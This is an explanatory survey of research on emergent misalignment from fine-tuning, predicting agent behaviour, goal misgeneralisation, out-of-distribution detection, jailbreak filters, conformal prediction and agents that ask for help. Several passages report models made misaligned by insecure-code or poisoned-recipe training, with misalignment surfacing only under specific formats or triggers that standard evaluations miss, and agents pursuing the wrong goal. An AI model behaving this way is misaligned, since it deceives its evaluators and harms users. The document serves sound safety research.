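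Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. The directions that cause misalignment differed between data sets. In one model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model lowered that rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in its counterpart trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

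These findings conflict less than they seem to. The steering experiments are good evidence that persona features can cause harmful answers, and the distance measurements suggest that fine-tuning affects some questions differently from others. However, the correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best-performing layer of each model. Distance also did not predict how answers changed when the experimenters added random tokens to a question. Li and colleagues obtained the effect with insecure code in models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, so the size threshold in Schreiber and Goldstein's results may depend on the questions and the scoring.

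The evidence on repairing misalignment is mixed. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw a faster recovery in a 14-billion-parameter model, after about 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths matched. This is a reason to check what a repair has changed, though it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-4o.

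A repair can also fail outside the questions used to test it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked the model to write its answers to the same questions as Python strings, which resemble the format of the training data, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

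The same researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. An evaluator who asked only the standard questions would have missed this.

### Predicting a decision from earlier decisions

Observing an agent for longer would reduce sampling error, but might still not determine how the agent behaves in other environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) analyses how much an observer could infer from unlimited observations of an agent in one environment. They assume that the agent acts as if it consulted a causal world model, a set of rules for how each variable depends on others and on hidden causes. The agent chooses the decision with the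 highest expected utility in that model, where utility is a score between 0 and 1. The model only has to reproduce the agent's behaviour, so the result does not depend on how the agent works internally.

The agent must also be "grounded", meaning that for every possible decision, its world model assigns all observed outcomes the same probabilities as the training environment does. The observer knows these probabilities, but many world models fit them, and the observer does not know which one the agent uses. After a change in the environment, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative in every world model that fits. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Even weak predictability would be valuable if the excluded decision were the dangerous one.

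Theorem 1 in the paper covers a change that fixes a variable Z at a value z. Cases in which Z already had this value in training show what happens under z. For the rest, the observer has to allow for the worst. To rule out a decision b in favour of a decision a, the observer assumes that a would fail in every unseen case and b would succeed in every one. If a still comes out ahead, b is excluded. If c stands for the context that the agent observes before deciding, the lowest possible expected utility of a and the highest possible expected utility of b are:

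Low(a) = E_a(Y | c, z) × P_a(c, z) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z))

High(b) = (E_b(Y | c, z) × P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z))

Here Y is the utility, and E_a and P_a are the averages and probabilities observed in training when the agent takes decision a. The term 1 − P_a(z) is the share of unseen cases. It also appears in the denominators because any of these cases might end up in context c after the change. The agent is weakly predictable exactly when Low(a) > High(b) for some pair of decisions. Otherwise, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however long they observe.

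### Two world models for one medical agent

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure is also either 0 or 1, with 1 being better, and utility is 1 if the patient recovers. Patients belong to five equally common types, which neither the agent nor the observer can see. After training, the agent will treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The table shows two world models that agree on everything in training. In each pair, the first entry is for treatment 0 and the second for treatment 1.

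| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Recovery in training | Recovery with the drug, model A | Recovery with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

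An agent with model A would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and an agent with model B would choose treatment 0. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in training. The observer therefore cannot tell from training observations which model the agent uses.

The theorem gives the range over all world models that fit. There is no context in this example, so both denominators equal 1. In training, 40% of patients had blood pressure 1 and recovered under treatment 1, while 20% had blood pressure 1 and recovered under treatment 0. The other 60% of patients are unseen cases. The preference gap is the expected utility of one treatment minus that of the other:

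- Treatment 1 minus treatment 0 is at least 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.
- Treatment 0 minus treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

Both minimums are negative, so each treatment is worse than the other in some world model that fits, and the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B reaches the first minimum. Model A gives −0.6 for the second, but a model in which all the unseen patients recover under treatment 1 and none recover under treatment 0 would give −0.8.

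The prediction improves if the new condition was common in training, because fewer cases are then unseen. Among patients with blood pressure 1, treatment 1 cured all and treatment 0 cured half. Suppose 90% of the training patients have blood pressure 1 and these rates stay the same. The observed cases then give treatment 1 a lead of 0.45, and the unseen cases can reduce it by at most 0.1. The lead is therefore at least 0.35, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. With these recovery rates, the observer can do this only if more than two thirds of patients have blood pressure 1.

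If a condition never occurred in training, the minimum gap is −1, which provides no information. The same holds if the agent learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed but not how. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range if the agent is grounded in all of them.

### What the assumptions cost

These bounds assume a very competent agent. Real agents make errors about the effects of their actions, especially actions they have rarely tried. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the agent's probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, the two minimums in the medical example fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.

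Real agents also don't always choose the best option. If an agent reliably avoids a decision only when the alternative is better by some margin, its choice is predictable only if the minimum gap exceeds that margin. In the version with 90% of patients, an agent that overlooks differences smaller than 0.4 would be unpredictable again, because the guaranteed gap is only 0.35. The CoinRun agent fits the optimality assumption poorly for a different reason, which is that its choice of actions and its critic favoured different places.

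The most demanding assumption is that the observer knows what the agent is maximising. This assumption fails if the agent has learned a substitute goal. If the observer has no information about how that goal relates to the intended utility, they can't rule anything out. Partial information helps a little. If the agent's own measure of success agrees with recovery in at least 90% of the cases in which the patient recovers, the minimums in the medical example are at least −0.64 and −0.82.

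Knowledge of causal structure, by contrast, can tighten the bounds. The medical example is hard because a hidden patient type affects both blood pressure and recovery, so patients who naturally have blood pressure 1 may differ from those who need a drug to reach it. If chance alone had determined blood pressure in training, the two groups would be alike. The recovery rates of 100% and 50% would then also apply to patients on the drug, and an agent whose world model included this fact would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, which rules out only some hidden common causes, also gives tighter bounds than the data alone.

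The CoinRun experiment with 2% of coins in random places shows how much random placement can matter. Theorem 1 alone would leave at least 98% of cases unseen and could not rule out "go right". But because the experimenters placed those coins at random, nothing else about the levels explained their positions, and a small number of them gave information about all the others.

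## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model's output may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an input looks and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. A person or a fallback program can then take over, as the next section describes. Most detectors use quantities that a trained model computes anyway, such as its confidence or its internal features, so they add little computation but depend on what the model learned.

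The difficulty varies with the type of shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) calls a shift semantic if it introduces classes absent from the training data. A classifier of cats and dogs cannot label an aeroplane correctly, because "aeroplane" is not one of its possible answers. A cartoon of a cat is an example of covariate shift, and the classifier may still label it correctly.

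### Measuring a detector

The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar inputs. It is 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for a score that contains no information. Some papers swap the two groups and report the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing gives 0.5. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

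A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most of what it is meant to catch. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers that distinguish machine-written from human text. Like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, they compare a score with a threshold. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.976 on the benchmark it was trained for and 0.920 on another. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, it caught 78.4% of machine-written texts on the first benchmark and 4.2% on the second. Shen and colleagues found that such classifiers can give near-certain "machine" scores to human texts on unfamiliar subjects. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those texts also misses most machine-written ones.

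A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector has an FPR95 of 60%. It catches 40 of the 100, but it also flags 5% of the familiar inputs, which is 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of its flags are correct.

### Scores from a trained classifier

The table lists four common scores. The first two use the classifier's logits, and the other two use its features, the list of numbers z that the classifier computes just before the logits.

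| Score | Calculation | Looks unfamiliar if |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | the largest of the class probabilities | low |
| Energy | −log(e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + …) | high |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | the smallest value, over classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | high |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | the distance from z to the k-th closest training example | high |

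In the third row, μ_c is the average feature list for class c in the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how the features vary within classes.

Softmax probability and energy can rank two pictures in opposite orders of familiarity. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives logits of 9, 8 and 0 to a photograph of a cat beside a dog, and 3, 0 and 0 to a photograph of an aeroplane.

| Picture | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
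|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9, 8, 0 | 0.73 | −9.3 |
| Aeroplane | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | −3.1 |

The cat and dog are less familiar by softmax probability, because the two leading logits are close together. The aeroplane is less familiar by energy, because none of its logits is large. Energy gives the better answer here, but it is also unreliable far from the training data. The largest logit usually grows without limit along the rays described earlier, on which softmax confidence tends to 1, so the energy falls and the input looks increasingly familiar.

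Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from a class mean, relative to their usual spread. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 within a class and another has a standard deviation of 1, a deviation of 10 in the first is ordinary, while a deviation of 5 in the second is very unusual. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distances are 1 and 25. The method assumes that each class forms a single round or oval cloud. If the training examples of a class form a ring instead, a point at the centre of the ring has a Mahalanobis distance of zero despite being far from every example. Nearest-neighbour distance would flag that point, but the detector must store and search the training features.

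Newer scores have not clearly replaced the oldest one, maximum softmax probability. Li and colleagues report that simple methods like it tend to match the state of the art, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

### Uncertain is not the same as unfamiliar

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Logits indicate how hard it is to choose among the known classes, and distances indicate whether the features are unusual.

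Training does not push a classifier to learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier could tell cats from trucks without the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

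To estimate how common this problem is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using their features. Even with this training on unfamiliar images, which a real detector never gets, the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. With features from the largest model tested, a vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was still below 0.95 on new classes that resemble those in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong because a non-linear detector might do better with the same features.

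Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

Scores based on logits have two further weaknesses. First, they can flag familiar images as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The second weakness, missing unfamiliar images, is more dangerous. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the scores' average FPR95 was above 60%, so most unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

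Results on text looked even worse. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. Its FPR95 was above 95% on one other data set, SNLI, and above 92% on another, QNLI, about what an uninformative score would give. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers as the model's training data. If the model answers SNLI questions well, its confidence is appropriate and flagging them would only be a nuisance. A low detection rate is therefore a problem mainly when the model also answers the missed inputs wrongly.

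### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

An obvious remedy is to show the classifier some unfamiliar inputs during training. In outlier exposure, the training program minimises

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α × E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the usual average error on familiar examples. The second is the average error on outliers x′, for which the target output u gives every class the same probability. The weight of the second term is α. With ten classes, the classifier learns to give each class a probability of 10% on the outliers, so a low maximum probability suggests that an input is unfamiliar.

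Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the small photographs used in the experiments on confidence. It improved detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. However, accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift fell by more than 10%, presumably because the classifier had learned to assign low confidence to pictures it could otherwise have recognised.

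Adding a class called "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This approach is sensible when the developer knows roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect, but each strange object on a road may differ from the training examples in a new way.

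Another approach detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring disagreement among several networks, or among several plausible settings of one network's weights. Their answers are expected to agree on inputs similar to the training data and differ on others. But as the training data grow, the plausible settings converge, and so do their answers on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that this kind of detection got worse with more training data.

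### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of its inputs, whereas a classifier learns only what separates its classes. The generative model can therefore assign each input a likelihood, and unlikely inputs can be flagged. This seems more principled than relying on a classifier, but it can miss unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

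A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. In practice, almost every run of 1,000 tosses contains about 600 heads, and anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would suspect a different coin. Each mixed sequence is less likely than all heads, but there are so many mixed sequences that one of them almost always occurs. Similarly, a plain, smooth image can have a high likelihood without resembling anything the model was trained on.

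Another approach is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. There are several ways to define a typical input, and Li and colleagues point out that they can lead to very different detectors, with no clear reason to choose one. Likelihood also depends on how the inputs are represented. For example, converting pixel brightness to a logarithmic scale can reverse which of two images has the higher density without changing what either image shows.

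A more accurate generative model doesn't solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x given unfamiliar)/p(x), and a model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the true density of the familiar values flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, would flag the largest values and reach 0.92.

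The same conflict appeared with real features. Li and colleagues modelled the features of ImageNet pictures with one bell-shaped cluster per class. As they made the clusters fit less well, detection steadily improved.

### Why detection is not learnable in general

In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection is not learnable in general. Learnable here means that some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

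The bell curves show one obstacle. Suppose half of all values are unfamiliar, and these are centred on either 2 or −2. The best detector flags everything above 1 in the first case and everything below −1 in the second, and is wrong 16% of the time in each. But the familiar examples are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from them returns the same detector. The best compromise flags values beyond about 1.34 in either direction and is wrong about 22% of the time. Adding familiar examples cannot remove this difference, because they carry no information about where the unfamiliar values are centred.

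Detection becomes learnable when the possible inputs are restricted enough. For example, if there are finitely many possible inputs and the familiar and unfamiliar ones never overlap, a detector can list everything in the training data and flag the rest. Once the list contains every familiar input, the detector makes no errors. In the tile factory described earlier, that list would have seven entries. But the detector doesn't predict whether the model will get a new combination wrong. It would flag a green circle just as it flags a star, even if the model could sort green circles correctly.

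### Detectors for language models

For language models, the training data are usually secret, so researchers often look for unusual internal activity instead. The researchers behind *At the Edge of Understanding*, who counted active features in texts with typos, also combined two signs of unfamiliarity in a single score:

F(x) = (reconstruction error)/s + Σ zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first term is large if the sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's internal activity poorly. The number s is the median error on the autoencoder's own training data. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature was active. A feature that was active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its strength, while one that was active on half of them adds nothing. Rare features therefore raise the score most. (The paper calls this an energy score, but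 it is unrelated to the energy computed from logits.)

Successful jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) also scored as unfamiliar on the autoencoder's measures. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the autoencoder was trained on chat conversations, not on Llama's own training data. A high score may therefore mean that a prompt is unusual for a chat, even though Llama was trained on plenty of similar text.

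Some safety filters resemble detectors of unfamiliar inputs but are built to recognise known kinds of harm. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) trained a filter on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. For each layer of a language model, they found the direction that best separates the two groups, then measured how far a new prompt's activity moves along these directions from layer to layer. On a benchmark of jailbreaks, the filter's best F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 98.4 out of 100. This is a good result for a known category, but it is little evidence that the filter would catch a request that is harmful in a way that no labelled example was.

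The oldest score, the probability a model gives its chosen answer, is still informative for language models, but more about errors than about unfamiliar inputs. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, this probability did not match how often the chosen answer was right. Correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. A detector could therefore rank answers by probability even if the percentages are wrong.

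### Agents and the misplaced coin

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is hard for a detector to catch because its movements don't look confused. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues had found that agents run past a coin that is not in its usual place. At each step, a detector decided whether the agent would act on its own or ask a mentor, a second agent trained with randomly placed coins, to choose the action. The experimenters ran every method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin when it asked for help at the same rate under each method.

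The first experiments had the agent ask for help based on one of five measures of uncertainty about its next action, including the maximum softmax probability. The agent did better with each measure than with no help, and there was no significant difference among the five. But it mostly asked for help when it had reached the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin, so most requests came after the mistake.

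They then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible ball and scores new ones by their distance from the ball's centre. It barely beat the measures of uncertainty when applied to the screen image. It did better when applied to the agent's internal features, but only about as well as asking at random with a fixed probability at each step, which clearly beat all five measures of uncertainty.

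To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the altered levels to decide when to ask, which no real detector could do. Both did far better than every detector, but they used different cues:

| Information available to the program | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

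The program that used the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay, rather than in response to the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. This is the same problem as with the dogs that looked like cats, because training never required the agent to represent the coin separately.

Plaut reports a follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor keeps control until the end of the level. Deep SVDD and a method based on an ensemble of networks did no better than a coin toss at the start of each level. The two best methods were maximum softmax probability and asking the mentor with a fixed probability at each step.

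That rule ignores everything on the screen, but the agent is more likely to have asked for help the longer a level lasts. With a probability of 2% per step, it has asked in 18% of levels that last 10 steps and in 87% of levels that last 100. The mentor therefore tends to take over in levels that the agent has failed to finish. Maximum softmax probability may have done better than in the first study because a late request is less of a problem when the mentor can go back for the coin.

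Plaut notes that the simple rule works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If reaching the wall caused damage, a rule that waits for a lack of success would often act too late. He also suggests that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than those that detection research usually studies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) introduced a benchmark framework for detection in reinforcement learning, motivated by sensor malfunctions, disturbances and slow changes in the environment. A method that detects those changes would not necessarily detect a moved coin.

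### Inputs nobody foresaw

A developer can control one of a detector's two error rates, how often it flags familiar inputs, without knowing anything about unfamiliar ones. If 5% of a large held-out set of familiar inputs score above the threshold, about 5% of future familiar inputs will too, as long as they come from the same distribution. This holds even if the score is useless for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

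There is no corresponding calculation for the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. A test on house numbers gives the rate for house numbers, and the rate for other unfamiliar inputs may be entirely different. In the worst case it is zero, because every detector that accepts any input outside its training data also accepts some set of unfamiliar inputs, and all the unfamiliar inputs it receives in use could come from that set. Without further assumptions, the only way to rule this out is to flag everything that isn't an exact copy of a training example, including nearly every new photograph.

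A stronger guarantee requires specifying which factors can vary. If only shape and colour can vary in the tile factory, and the detector reads both correctly, it can flag every combination missing from training, including ones nobody thought to test. But if a cracked red square arrives, the detector will pass it as an ordinary red square, because it has no factor for cracks.

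## Abstaining, asking for help and other ways to limit harm on unfamiliar inputs

When a detector flags an input as unfamiliar, the system can give a vaguer answer, ask a person, fall back on a harmless default or reject actions that might cause harm. Researchers have proved guarantees for each of these responses, and every proof assumes some connection between the unfamiliar case and familiar ones.

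### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts how long an ambulance will take, and the dispatcher wants a range that contains the true time with 90% probability. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on past journeys.
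2. Take 99 other journeys, called the calibration set, and record how far the model's prediction was from the true time in each. These errors are the scores.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new journey, return every time within the cut-off of the prediction.

If the 90th smallest error is 4 minutes and the model predicts 11 minutes, the range is 7 to 15 minutes.

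The guarantee assumes that the 99 calibration journeys and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. If no errors are tied, the new journey's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, but a bad model has large errors, which make its ranges wide.

The 90% is an average, like the average-error guarantees described earlier, so the ranges could be wrong on every journey in snow if such journeys are rare. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that it is impractical to guarantee 90% for almost every individual input, whatever the distribution, because the ranges would have to be infinitely long on average wherever inputs never repeat exactly.

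### Weights for a shifted distribution

Exchangeability fails if the journeys in use come from a different distribution than the calibration journeys. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this when only the frequency of the inputs changes (covariate shift). They give each input x a weight w(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in calibration. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is unknown and so counts as infinite.

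The table shows the result when all 99 calibration journeys have weight 1.

| Weight of the new case | Total weight | 90% of the total | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90th smallest score |
| 5 | 104 | 93.6 | 94th smallest score |
| 11 | 110 | 99 | largest score |
| 12 | 111 | 99.9 | infinite |

If the new case's weight is above 11, it has more than 10% of the total weight. The calibration scores then have less than 90%, so the range becomes unbounded. A classifier would instead return a set that contains every class.

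Suppose it snowed on 1% of calibration journeys but snows on half of the journeys in use. A snowy journey then has a weight of 50, and it gets a finite range only if the weights of the calibration journeys add up to at least 450. Since those weights average about 1, the dispatcher needs roughly 450 calibration journeys, of which only four or five would be snowy.

If it never snowed during calibration, the weight of a snowy journey is a positive number divided by zero, and the theorem excludes this case. No other method could guarantee a finite range either, because data without snow are the same whether snow adds five minutes to a journey or five hours. For any finite range, some delay would put the true time outside it, so a guarantee needs an extra assumption about snow, such as a maximum delay.

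The correction can work well within the support. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, aiming for ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal ranges did so 90.2% of the time without a shift, but only 82.2% after the experimenters changed how often different inputs occurred. Using the correct weights brought this back to 90.8%.

In practice the weights are unknown. The experimenters estimated them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones, which gave 91.0%. One type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99. This was reasonable in their experiment because they drew all the new inputs from the original data. In deployment, however, the cap could replace an infinite range, which is a useful warning,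 with a finite range that has no guarantee.

The method also assumes that the distribution in use is fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that this rules out distributions that depend on the training data, and describes an extension that covers them. This matters for agents because what an agent has learned affects which situations it encounters.

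### Asking a mentor

An agent can't use an unbounded range to decide what to do, but someone else may know. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every kind of behaviour to see what works, which is unacceptable if a single error can cause irreparable harm.

At each step the agent observes an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. Even with a 99.9% chance at each step, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding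 catastrophe minus its own.

The agent also needs some way to transfer what the mentor shows it to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe on x. If x′ is close to x, copying what the mentor did for x′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do for x. The constant L limits how quickly the risk can grow with distance.

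This assumption is not enough on its own. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own safe action out of two, and the mentor always chooses it. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there, so it makes about 450,000 errors. Local generalisation keeps the risk of each error low, at 1 in 40,000 on average, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is still well below 1 in 10,000. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks a question tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, the highest possible value.

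They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is one sufficient condition. With two possible actions, this is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign every combination of actions. Rules such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than d metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at 30 metres but not at 20. Under this condition, the inputs must also be spread out, so that no small region is far more likely than under a uniform distribution.

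The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives each policy the same weight. At each step, it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action that policy proposes.
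3. It searches the stored answers for a nearby input on which the mentor took the same action. If there is one, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

The weights limit how many errors the agent makes, and the search for a nearby precedent limits how dangerous each error can be. The precedent must involve the same action, because the mentor braking in a similar situation is no evidence that accelerating is safe.

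Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The table gives the rates for inputs described by n numbers, omitting logarithmic factors and assuming that the inputs stay within a fixed region.

| n | Bound on regret | To halve it, multiply T by | Bound on share of steps with a question | To halve it, multiply T by |
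|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | 8 | T^(−1/6) | 64 |
| 2 | T^(−1/5) | 32 | T^(−1/10) | 1,024 |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | 2 million | T^(−1/42) | 4 trillion |

These are upper bounds, so an agent may do better. But for inputs as complex as camera images, the theorem mainly shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient. It gives little reason to expect this soon.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so the agent can have low regret and still be dangerous if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

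Measuring distance is probably the hardest part in practice. The algorithm works with any description of the inputs for which local generalisation holds, and the distance could come from an OOD detector. In the CoinRun experiments described earlier, however, the agent's internal features did not represent the coin. Two levels with the coin in different places could therefore have almost identical features even though they require different actions, and the agent would not ask for help.

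A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to environments where actions permanently change what happens next and the agent also has to earn reward. The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

### A safe fallback instead of a mentor

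A mentor may be unavailable or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, which always earns a reward of 0. Otherwise, the agent commits to following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees the result only if it commits.

One point in the input space represents fully familiar conditions, where committing is beneficial. An input's distance from that point measures how unfamiliar it is, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret is how much less reward the agent gets than it would by making the best choice at every step.

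Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret. But if every input is far away, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that the average regret per step tends to zero. Suppose all T inputs are at distance T, and committing could either earn 1 each time or lose about L × T each time. An agent that never commits may miss a total reward of T, while one that commits once may lose about as much in a single step.

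Their algorithm abstains on every input farther away than ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. It divides the region inside that limit into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that doing so is harmful. The agent can still make errors, but the distance limit keeps each loss to roughly L × 14 at most, apart from random noise. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret per step tends to zero. In n dimensions, total regret grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus the expected number of inputs beyond the limit.

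This guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor, where the total regret tends to zero. The algorithm must also know L and the amount of noise in the rewards. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable. Any fixed loss in the model becomes negligible over a long enough run, which is not true of a death.

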